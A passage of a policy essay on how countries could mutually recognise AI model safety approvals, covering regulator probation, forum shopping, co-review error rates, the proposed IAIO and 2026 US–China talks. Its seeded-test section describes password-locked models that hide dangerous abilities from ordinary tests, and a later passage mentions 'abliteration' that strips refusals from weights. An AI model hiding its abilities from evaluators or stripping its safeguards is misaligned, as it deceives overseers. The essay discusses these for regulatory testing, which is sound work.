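A new member could start on probation. It would test models and share its findings, but an established member would repeat the tests, and other members would not have to accept the newcomer's approvals until enough of their results had matched.

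Older systems have had similar provisional grades. According to an FAA history of the programme, the FAA had a "conditional" Category II and an "unacceptable" Category III until it merged them in 2000. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 WHO published a temporary list of 12 medical-device regulators that may become Listed Authorities after evaluation. WHO (2026) leaves responsibility for using the list with the regulators and buyers who consult it. WHO can give a provisional grade because nobody has to act on it, and an AI scheme would also need to leave others free not to act on a regulator's grade during probation.

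A regulator can be careful during probation, while others are watching, and relax afterwards. Probation may also never end for a country with few developers, because no one will apply for approval there. The established members could give newcomers public models to test, but the newcomers could look up the published results, so the members would need models whose abilities nobody outside the scheme knew.

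### Seeded test models

Assessors regularly test medical laboratories with samples whose contents are already known. An AI scheme could test regulators in the same way. A partner laboratory would train a published model further until it could do something dangerous, hide that ability from ordinary tests and submit the model through a cooperating developer. Researchers already build models that hide their abilities by performing badly unless the prompt contains a password. The batch should also include harmless models, because otherwise a regulator that refused everything would get a perfect score.

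Ten seeded models would be enough to catch most lenient regulators, but not to show that a regulator is good. Suppose, as earlier, that a careful regulator wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models and a lenient one 30%. If each judges ten dangerous models independently and fails by approving two or more, the lenient regulator fails 85% of the time and the careful one 8.6%. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly approves fewer than 5% of dangerous models, a regulator would have to refuse 59 in a row. Few schemes could run that many tests, and variants of the same base model would be too alike to count as separate ones.

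Seeded models have other drawbacks. Each one is deliberately dangerous, and any regulator that receives a copy could have it stolen. A regulator that sees three applications a year may guess which one is seeded. The test also covers only dangers its designers had thought of, so a group of regulators could all pass and still miss the same new dangerous ability.

### Automatic suspension

If members must vote to downgrade a partner, they may hesitate to offend an ally or vote to punish a rival. An agreement could instead list events that suspend recognition without a vote, such as a failed seeded test, an expired grade or the regulator losing its power to refuse a release. Other members could still use the suspended regulator's reports as evidence, but its approvals would no longer bind them. The deadline that could have ended the EU–US drug annex worked in a similar way.

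Automatic rules would also suspend careful regulators by chance. If ten careful members each faced the seeded test above once a year, at least one would fail in about 59% of years. Suspending a member only after it failed a second batch of ten would cut the chance of a wrongful suspension in any year to about 7%. But it would catch the lenient regulator only 72% of the time, and that regulator's approvals would have to stay frozen during the second batch.

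Downgrading a large member would be harder. Suspending the United States would cut the scheme off from the regulator closest to many leading developers, and the other members might ignore their own rule when it mattered most. A small member could not expect the same exception. Publishing the test results, without details that would help attackers, would at least make the exception visible.

A government might also get a rival's regulator suspended by cutting off its access to models. Washington reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, and Britain could have lost its vote on a release under a rule that suspended any regulator without access. The agreement should therefore not penalize a regulator for a loss of access that another member caused, and should suspend that member's own approvals until it restores the access.

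## Keeping approvals from moving to the most lenient member

Suspending a bad regulator takes time, and developers may learn which regulator is easiest to satisfy before the other members do. If the agreement lets developers choose where to apply, they can take their models to that regulator. Lawyers call this forum shopping, after the practice of suing in whichever court seems most likely to rule in one's favour.

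### Why applications drift

Suppose one member's approval permits a release in all ten member countries, and a developer expects some regulators to refuse its model. The developer compares how long each regulator tests, how hard it tries to bring out dangerous abilities and how often it has refused, then applies to the one most likely to approve. That regulator's country collects the fee and perhaps gains a new office, a data centre or a reputation as the place to launch models. The other nine countries lose the fee, but the model still reaches their citizens. Their ministers may ask why developers are leaving, and the quickest way for officials to win some back is to require less of applicants.

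Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analysed how the owner of an idea chooses among private certifiers to persuade possible users of its worth. In their earlier working paper, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the owner and how much they care about quality for users. Users can protect themselves to some extent by giving less weight to a friendly certifier's endorsement. A single-approval agreement removes this protection because its members have promised to treat the friendliest regulator's approval like any other.

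Keeping refusals secret makes forum shopping easier. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines why certifiers often don't reveal whom they have turned down. One reason is that applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Rejected sellers can then apply to a less demanding certifier, and a developer could do the same if regulators kept their refusals confidential.

Both weak and lenient members can attract such applicants. A weak member misses dangerous abilities because it lacks skilled testers or computing power. A lenient member could find them but gains by not looking hard. Training and money would help a weak member, but a lenient member's incentives have to change. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two apart from approvals alone. Refusals offer a clue, because a weak member will probably also refuse some safe models, while a lenient one will refuse very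 little.

### What a shift in applications does to the error rate

As before, nine of the ten regulators wrongly approve 5% of dangerous models and the lenient one approves 30%, but this time each developer may apply only once. If developers spread their applications evenly, the scheme wrongly approves (9 × 5% + 30%) / 10, or 7.5%, of dangerous models. If 80% of the applications go to the lenient member, the rate rises to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 25%, even though no regulator has changed its standards.

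If the lenient member receives a share *s* of the applications, the rate is 5% + 25% × *s*. To keep the rate below 10%, the other members would have to keep that share below a fifth.

The other members might not notice the lenient member's larger share of applications, because the share that matters is its share of dangerous models, and developers of safe models have little reason to move. Suppose a scheme has ten members and developers submit 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. If developers spread the 80 safe models evenly and send 16 of the dangerous ones to the lenient member, it receives 24 applications. That is well above an even share of ten, but a fast, well-staffed regulator might attract as many. The scheme would still approve 25% of the dangerous models.

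### One certificate for the whole European market

Europe's medical-device system is the closest working example of this arrangement. Before a company can sell a medium- or high-risk device in the EU, it needs a certificate from a notified body, a type of independent assessor that the AI Act also uses. Most notified bodies are private organisations. Each country designates and supervises its own, but a manufacturer can hire one from any member state and sell throughout the EU with its certificate.

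The manufacturer pays the notified body, so the body has a reason to keep it happy. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body describes itself as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treats clinical data as commercially sensitive. One email is weak evidence about the industry, but the European Commission had broader concerns. Its *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reported signs of significant differences in how deeply notified bodies examined devices and how well countries supervised them. The notified bodies acknowledged these differences.

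### The PIP implants and the sham hip

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland attested that breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) met the safety rules. PIP had declared that it used silicone gel approved for medical use, but it filled many of the implants with industrial silicone. The fraud went undetected until 2010 because nobody had tested the implants in a laboratory and the auditors always announced their visits. European law already let notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland arrive unannounced, but according to the Commission they had never used that power.

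Doctors' reports of unusually frequent ruptures eventually led France's regulator to investigate, and it recalled the implants on 29 March 2010. The Commission told all member states on 26 April, and they withdrew the implants from their markets over the following weeks and months. By then up to 400,000 women worldwide had received them. A scientific committee advising the Commission found in 2014 that the data did not justify removing implants that were still intact, so the medical harm may have been smaller than the scandal suggested.

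The PIP case is better evidence of weak checking than of forum shopping. The Commission's account does not suggest that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, and since every notified body announced its audits, PIP would probably have passed another one's audits too. In the criminal case, the French courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

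A 2012 undercover investigation by the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph shows a certifier's incentive to be lenient more clearly. Reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company seeking European certification for a metal-on-metal hip implant that did not exist. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul with a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. "We only focus on how to help our clients," one of its staff said. They said they had more than 1,000 clients, offered a "competitive" fee and presented access to the European market as effectively guaranteed.

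The Seoul meeting shows that the firm was selling leniency, and that a company from outside Europe could seek it through an agent in a third country. But the meeting was a sales pitch, so it doesn't establish that the Czech body would have certified the implant after reading the file. The reporters were looking for a lax certifier, so their account doesn't show how many manufacturers do the same.

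### Devices approved first in Europe

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received European approval between 2005 and 2010. They searched public and commercial databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016, and found at least one for 27% of the 232 devices approved first in the EU, including those with no American approval, and 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States.

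The researchers then adjusted for time, medical field, regulatory pathway and company size. At any given time, a device approved first in the EU was about 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). For recalls alone, the ratio was 4.6, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

Recall rates depend on how dangerous the devices are as well as how well they were reviewed. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that American devices approved through the FDA's strictest route had 2.7 times the recall hazard of devices cleared through a lighter one. The riskiest devices have to take the strict route, so this doesn't show that strict review makes devices worse. The same confounding could affect the transatlantic comparison. According to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More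 Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, the median gap between European and American approval was one month for devices on the lighter American route and 36.3 months for those needing a full new approval. If risky devices were more likely to reach Europe first, some of the difference in recalls would come from the devices themselves. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for the regulatory pathway, but that probably didn't remove this effect completely.

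If companies deliberately took riskier products to the easier authority, the confounding would be part of the problem that an AI scheme has to worry about. But the study can't show whether companies did this. It also compares Europe as a whole with the United States, and comparing strict notified bodies with lenient ones would be a better test of forum shopping among members of one scheme.

Europe also asked for less evidence. The FDA required proof that a high-risk device was effective, while notified bodies certified only its safety and performance. *Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (2025) found that none of 71 widely used high-risk heart devices approved in Europe between 2000 and 2021 had a randomised trial conducted and reported before approval. The recall gap may therefore be due more to a low common standard than to notified bodies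 competing to be lenient.

### What changed after 2013

In February 2012, the European Commission and the member states agreed on a plan for tighter controls. Between January 2013 and November 2014, teams from several countries carried out 25 voluntary joint assessments of notified bodies in 23 countries. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) made joint assessment compulsory. Officials from two other member states and the Commission now take part when a country assesses a notified body, and they write their own report. Every other member can read the documents, ask questions and make recommendations. The home country still makes the decision but must explain why if it rejects a recommendation.

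A designation lasts at most five years. The home country must review a sample of each body's files and watch its auditors at work, at least once a year for bodies with more than 100 clients and every 18 months for the rest. When the country needs to check a body's compliance, it must visit unannounced or at short notice.

Some notified bodies left the market. Clinica's *More Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* counted 58, down from a peak of about 80 between 2000 and 2010. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 raised the requirements for clinical evidence and made every notified body apply for a new designation. Its Article 53 also addresses forum shopping by barring manufacturers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requiring them to tell a new notified body about any earlier refusal or withdrawn application.

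The European Commission judged its own joint assessments useful for harmonising how countries interpret the criteria, but that judgement concerns the assessors, not the safety of the devices. Hwang and colleagues studied only devices from before the reforms, so their study can't show whether the reforms worked. The drawbacks are easier to see. According to a Council of the European Union document, very few notified bodies had been designated when the new rules took effect, which caused bottlenecks in certification. An AI scheme that vetted its regulators equally strictly might also begin with too few of them.

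### Ships can choose a flag but must still enter a port

Shipowners have long been able to choose their regulators. A merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, which is responsible for its safety certificates and crew standards. Many owners register their ships in countries they have little other connection to, such as Panama or Liberia, partly because taxes and costs are lower there. Critics call these countries' flags "flags of convenience". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag country but doesn't define the term.

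Port inspection corrects some of the damage. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. They also publish each flag's record and inspect ships from flags with poor records more often, so an owner who picks a lax flag risks expensive delays. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registers, have spent years on the group's white list of flags with good records. Countries can apparently compete for registrations without letting standards collapse if other countries inspect the ships.

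Port inspectors who miss a fault in a ship get another chance on its next voyage. A published model never has to return for inspection, so partners in an AI scheme would have to do all their checking before publication. The remedies below therefore concern who reviews an application and what they gain from approving it.

### Assigning the home regulator

An agreement could assign each application to a regulator instead of letting developers choose one. The simplest rule would assign it to the country where the developer trained the model. But a developer can rent computers in another country for a few months, and Moonshot and Alibaba already rely heavily on data centres abroad. Many published models also start from another company's weights, so two countries might both count as the place of training.

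Assigning approvals by the location of a company's headquarters makes it harder to choose a lenient regulator, although a company can set up a subsidiary and name it as the developer. European data protection law assigns cases by a company's main establishment in the EU. Many American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, partly for tax reasons, so the Irish regulator leads many of the largest cases. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board made the Irish regulator increase a planned fine on WhatsApp. An agreement on AI models could define a model's home country as the one where the people directing its development do their work, and count a company and its subsidiaries as one developer.

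This rule would stop applications from moving, but it would also tie each developer to the government most likely to see it as a national champion. If half of all dangerous models came from developers in the lenient country, the scheme would wrongly approve 17.5% of them, even if no developer sought out a lenient regulator. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so the rule would leave much of the work to one or two regulators. Assigning the home regulator by lot would avoid this and bring the rate back to 7.5%.

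### Random co-reviewers and audits

A co-reviewer is a second regulator that tests the model before the approval takes effect. If the scheme picks the co-reviewer at random from the other nine members and requires both regulators to approve, a dangerous model that goes to the lenient member has a 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%, chance of release. The table assumes that regulators err independently, that each wrongly refuses 10% of safe models, and that 80% of dangerous models go to the lenient member, except where the scheme assigns models to members.

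| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no second check | 25% | 10% |
| Home regulator drawn by lot | 7.5% | 10% |
| Developer chooses, random audit of half the approvals | 13% | 14.5% |
| Developer chooses, random co-reviewer for every model | 1.3% | 19% |

The co-reviewer does well here partly because the calculation assumes its mistakes are independent of the home regulator's. If the home regulator also missed every dangerous model that the co-reviewer missed, 5% of dangerous models would get through. That is still a fifth of the rate without a second check, so co-review would be worth having even when regulators share their tests.

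Choosing the second regulator at random matters as much as having a second review, because two lenient members could approve each other's applications if the home regulator picked its partner. The scheme would have to exclude members that lack the staff for a full review, which would make the draw easier to predict. Each model would also need two sets of testers, and a second laboratory would have access to its weights.

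Audits are a cheaper but weaker safeguard. They can affect a release only if they take place before the approval takes effect, which makes them co-reviews of a sample of the models. Auditors could select part of that sample deliberately, for instance by including every application from a developer with no staff in the regulator's country, or any model that another member had refused. They could do this only if regulators had to report every application, refusal and withdrawal to each other. That would go further than the EU's device rules, under which notified bodies share refused certificates and withdrawn applications but not every application.

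Europe's file reviews assess how a notified body works rather than whether one device is safe. An AI scheme could likewise use later audits as evidence for grading a regulator. These audits would also help separate weak members from lenient ones, because an auditor who reads the file can see whether the testers tried and failed or hardly tried.

### Fees and other rewards

A regulator that keeps its application fees earns more when more developers apply. Members could pay a standard fee for each application into a common fund, and the fund could pay regulators for the testing they do, whether or not they approve the model. Paying by the hour would reward slow work, so the fund might pay a fixed amount for each kind of test.

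Pooling fees would help a weak regulator more than it would restrain a lenient one. A small regulator could have enough money to hire testers, since its income would no longer depend on the number of applicants. But the fee for one application is probably trivial compared with the investment in a new data centre, so a government could still be lenient to attract one. The agreement could forbid members to link approval to investment, but governments would rarely put such a bargain in writing, which would make the ban hard to enforce.

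### Making the approving state pay

If an approving state had to pay for the harm a wrong approval caused, it would have a financial reason not to be lenient. The PIP breast implant case shows how slowly liability can work. A French court found the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women would have to repay their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV Rheinland maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

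France's highest court then ordered a retrial in October 2018 (Associated Press, *French Court Overturns Breast Implant Ruling*). In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, at least €39 million in total. The court found that the certifier should have noticed that PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). Three months later the Paris appeals court dismissed many other plaintiffs' claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The highest court took up the conflicting judgments in 2023 (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023).

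In 2024, 14 years after the recall, that court ruled that the certifier could be liable because it should have carried out unannounced or specially prompted inspections, which might have revealed the defect. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, summarise the decisions. An AI agreement could likewise make a state liable for skipping a required test, which a tribunal can check, rather than for every harmful release.

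A state would be harder to sue than a private certifier. Courts generally can't hear claims against a foreign government for its official acts, so the members would have to accept a tribunal in the agreement itself. Victims would also struggle to prove that a hacker could not have done the same harm with another model. A state that feared large claims might refuse nearly every release.

Liability may also work better on the applicant than on the certifier. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston) models organisations that need a certificate before anyone will believe their statements. When applicants will buy certification at almost any price, making certifiers more liable reduces outsiders' trust in the certificates. Making applicants liable for false statements deters such statements and increases trust. The first result may apply to compulsory release approvals,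 since developers could hardly do without them. Penalising applicants would help against a developer that hid test results or split a model between subsidiaries, but it wouldn't deter one that honestly misjudged its model.

### Competition can also correct a regulator that is too strict

If developers can choose their regulator, a slow or needlessly strict one loses applicants, and its government has a reason to ask why. Assigning every application to a regulator removes that pressure, and could leave developers stuck with an office that takes a year to review a harmless model. Hwang told TCTMD that Europe does well at approving devices quickly, and that the FDA could be more efficient with breakthrough devices that have strong early evidence.

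Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, measured what Europe gained from its lighter rules for coronary stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, between 2004 and 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors, and stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. But Europeans knew less about their stents, because researchers had published a clinical trial for 20% of those sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved.

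Grennan and Town estimate that the American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy, and that Europe could have raised the total benefit from stents by 3–7% by requiring more testing. Europe also gained from American strictness, because its doctors learned from trials that companies had run for the FDA. If the United States had tested as lightly as the EU, Europe's benefit would have fallen by an estimated 6.4%. A lenient member's rules can therefore look better than they are, because that member uses evidence that stricter members made companies produce. If the stricter members relaxed their rules to win applicants back, everyone would lose that evidence.

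These estimates come from one product, and competition might have helped in a market where the stricter regulator was less careful or much slower. Competition is useful when it makes regulators faster and their instructions clearer, but dangerous when it leads them to require less of developers. Assigning a second reviewer at random could keep the useful competition while limiting the dangerous kind, because developers would still choose their home regulator but not the second laboratory. The main drawback is that the scheme would wrongly refuse 19% of safe models. Letting a refused developer try another pair of regulators would reduce that to under 4%, but would raise the share of dangerous models approved from 1.3% to about 2.5%. A developer could instead appeal to the technical panel that settles objections, which would see the first two regulators' logs and could request the missing test.

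## Deciding who joins, and dealing with developers outside

A random co-reviewer can only check developers that have to apply to a member. A developer in a country outside the scheme can publish its weights without approval, and people in member countries can download them as easily as those of an approved model. The choice of members therefore depends on where capable open-weight models come from, and at the moment most come from China.

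### Where the capable models come from

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, counts GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. Chinese models are also popular abroad. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, although China bans the site.

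As Hedlin notes, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. A scheme without China could therefore seldom delay a dangerous hacking model for much longer than that, though the gap may differ for biology.

Bringing in some of the missing developers helps little if several stay outside. Suppose that four outside developers would each take a year on average to match a refused model, independently and with exponentially distributed times. The first to succeed would take three months on average. Bringing one of the four into the scheme would lengthen that delay to four months, bringing in two would lengthen it to six, and bringing in three would lengthen it to a year, so most of the gain would come from the third. Real developers learn from each other's published models, so their times wouldn't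 be independent. The leading Chinese developers all answer to one government, so bringing that government into the scheme could cover them all.

The United States matters mainly because it is home to the leading closed-model laboratories and Hugging Face and, by an estimate that Hedlin cites, hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Britain would mainly contribute its testers. By one count, it produced only one significant AI model in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, but its testing institute has several times the budget of the American centre.

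### An organisation that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the main proposal for an institution to run such a scheme. Governments would found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would develop minimum standards with national regulators and then certify countries that met them, rather than companies or models. A country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The proposal borrows from ICAO, from the UN's shipping agency and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' defences against money laundering.

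Trager and colleagues sketch standards built on three kinds of licence. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, and would have to describe the training data and hardware to its regulator beforehand. The company would need a second licence, which would depend on its security and record. Data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 advanced chips, would also need a licence and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

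National regulators would inspect companies, because international inspectors at the leading companies might learn secrets that could then spread. A country that couldn't afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but it would still be responsible for punishing violations.

Trade restrictions would enforce the plan. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified ones of goods whose supply chains include AI, and could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to them. In the stronger version, a country could keep its certificate only if it had passed these bans into law. Governments normally hope that someone else will punish a violator, but under this plan they would do so by default and would have to organise to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version would take more political will to launch, and that a wider collapse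 might follow if a few large markets left.

They also suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The list shouldn't be fixed, because the ranking can change within a few years. A chart in their report lists 16 significant machine-learning systems from the United States in 2022, eight from Britain and three from China. The 2025 count that Hedlin cites may use different criteria, but China has almost certainly overtaken Britain since then.

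Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force as evidence that certifying a country can work. They report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are evidence that governments changed their rules, but not that money laundering fell.

An IAIO certificate would work like a trust category for a whole country. It would let members trade with the country but wouldn't oblige them to accept its approval of a particular model. The International Electrotechnical Commission's system, which Trager and colleagues describe, goes further, because its testing organisations review each other and countries aren't allowed to repeat their tests. A drafter who wanted mutual recognition would have to add a similar rule to the IAIO plan.

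### An import ban on something free

Suppose a company in a certified country wants to import a medical pump whose foreign designers used an open-weight model from an uncertified country, running it on their own computers. Nothing in the pump shows this, so customs officers would have to trust the manufacturer's declaration or audit its design records. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certifiers trace wood through every owner because nobody can tell certified timber by looking at it. That works because each owner buys the wood from the previous one and can keep the paperwork, but a free model can be downloaded without a seller or an invoice.

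The ban would also put most of its pressure on the wrong companies. When another country refuses a pump, the pump maker loses sales, but the developer that gave its weights away doesn't. The pump maker might then lobby its government to seek certification, which could sway a small country that depends on exports. To enforce the ban against China, members would have to turn away a large share of the goods they buy or accept doubtful declarations that Chinese manufacturers had used no Chinese AI. The ban would apply to members' own companies too, some of which build products on Chinese weights. It wouldn't affect hackers, whose use of the models worries governments most, because they don't export goods.

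Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and expect that export rules would have to change. They also argue for regulating before and during training, because a trained model is much harder to contain. The limits on inputs therefore suit open weights better than the import ban does, especially as chips are physical. American restrictions on rented computing power already seem to be slowing some Chinese developers, at least until they can switch to domestic chips.

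One proposed licence condition would require developers to prevent impermissible further training and unauthorised copying of their weights. Nobody who publishes weights can promise either, so a strict reading would forbid open releases of any model above the threshold, even by developers inside the scheme. The largest Chinese models have used about 20 times the threshold amount of computing. The scheme would need a separate rule for open releases.

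### Allies, rivals or everyone

| Members | Coverage of capable open-weight models | Trust | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries, including the United States | American, French and Canadian models, but not Chinese ones | Highest, since some already share intelligence | Good among members; chip and cloud restrictions on outsiders |
| The United States and China | Most of the leading models | Low | Each can only retaliate against the other |
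| Nearly all countries | Nearly all models | Uneven, and many members couldn't test a model | Depends on whether the large markets act |

Allied countries could start soonest. Trager and colleagues expect them to share sensitive information more willingly and to trust each other's judgement when they can't share it. But outsiders, including the developers that publish most of the capable models, would have less reason to respect rules they had no part in writing.

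**A US–China pair** would cover those developers, but most of the safeguards in the earlier sections need a third party. Two members can't hold a majority vote, draw a reviewer at random or appoint a neutral panel from among themselves. With the error rates assumed earlier, a rule that let either country approve for both would release nearly 10% of dangerous models. Requiring both to approve would cut that to 0.25%, but it would wrongly block 19% of safe models and let each government veto the other's releases for commercial reasons. But Trager and colleagues note that the Security Council's permanent members, which include both countries, share an interest in preventing smaller groups from using open models to threaten them.

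**Near-universal membership** would leave developers almost nowhere to move. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue for a system centred on the United Nations, and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also co-wrote the IAIO proposal with Trager and colleagues, but the two documents differ on enforcement. The IAIO proposal would use export limits to make countries comply, while Zeng and colleagues write that "technology control" has not effectively stopped AI from spreading and that zero-sum thinking leaves less room for cooperation.

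A very large scheme would also have to restrict who may approve a model. With 100 regulators at the assumed error rates, 99.4% of dangerous models would be released if any one regulator could permit a release, while fewer than one safe model in 30,000 would be released if any one could block it. Most members would therefore have to promise to respect decisions made by a few others, which many governments would find hard to accept. The United States seems unlikely to join at present, since President Trump has declared that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

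Trager and colleagues point out that a small club and a global scheme can coexist, with stricter standards in the club. For open weights, allies with capable laboratories could exchange full test files and commit to accepting each other's findings. A wider group that included China could promise much less, such as sending each other a model's test report 30 days before its release.

### Why open weights might suit two rivals

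Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for American and Chinese cooperation. Researchers anywhere can download a published model and check whether it meets an agreed standard, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model. Neither government therefore has to take the other's word or build special equipment for inspections. Both governments also want a thriving supply of open models, and a disaster caused by one could turn the public in both countries against open models.

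Loke and Casper point out that China and the United States already study open-weight models. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank has examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The American testing centre has evaluated DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper would begin with a technical working group instead of a treaty, and later agree on standards for high-risk open models.

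Hedlin also argues that if the United States and China both publish leading open models, each would give up something comparable by accepting a common rule, but if only China does, an American proposal for strict rules might look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

The argument's weakness is that outsiders can't start checking a model until its release. Suppose Beijing approves a model in March and American testers discover in April that a little further training makes it effective at carrying out attacks. By then people have already copied the weights, so the discovery can only affect how strictly other countries treat China's next approval. Published weights also show nothing about the models a regulator refused, and little about how thoroughly it tested the ones it approved.

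Checking models before release would require each government to have access to the other's unreleased models, which would create the risk of theft and the argument about secrecy that publication was supposed to avoid. Checking after release could still support an agreement made in advance, because a regulator has a reason to be careful if it expects a rival to test its approvals within weeks and publish the results. It has less reason if the rival may keep any weakness it finds for its own use, as an intelligence agency might prefer to do.

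### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

No government is known to have promised to accept another's finding on an AI model, but several moved closer to each other in autumn 2026. The American and Chinese governments had discussed an official AI dialogue in May without setting one up. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create a channel to communicate about such incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"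 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The remark closest to the subject of safety findings came from Bessent, in a speech in November. He expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* also lists model testing among the dialogue's subjects. Exchanging best practices could eventually lead to harmonised tests, but it gives neither side a safety finding to accept.

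When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on American television, but VOA reports that no written statement included it. The next day Trump told reporters the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's more general version, in which Xi said the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. There is no known public account of a November session of the dialogue itself.

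The rivalry continued alongside these talks. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips and rented computing power. Bessent said afterwards that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

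Nine other governments signed a longer text on 9 November, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies signed too: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, though they still could, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

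The signatories agreed to work on common methods for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository. A British regulator could use a Japanese result from that repository as evidence, which would be reliance. However, the detailed hacking results it would most need are probably too sensitive to publish. No signatory promises to accept another's results. The declaration uses the word "recognized" for safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise.

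The developers who signed acknowledged the risk that open-weight models face from "abliteration", which removes a model's refusals by altering its weights, and agreed that it is important to address this while preserving the benefits of openness. They also promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes published copies.

The recognition mentioned in Britain and Canada's October plan for interoperable standards concerns security practices, so the plan doesn't commit either country to accept the other's judgement of a model. According to the Cabinet Office announcement, the two countries will also hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and explore staff exchanges, which could let testers watch each other at work.

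A deal between the United States and China, the two most important governments, would also have no safety findings on open models to recognise. The United States reportedly leaves open-weight models out of its pre-release review, and China's draft export rules would license most open releases automatically. Each would have to start making such findings before the other could accept them.

### When a developer outside publishes anyway

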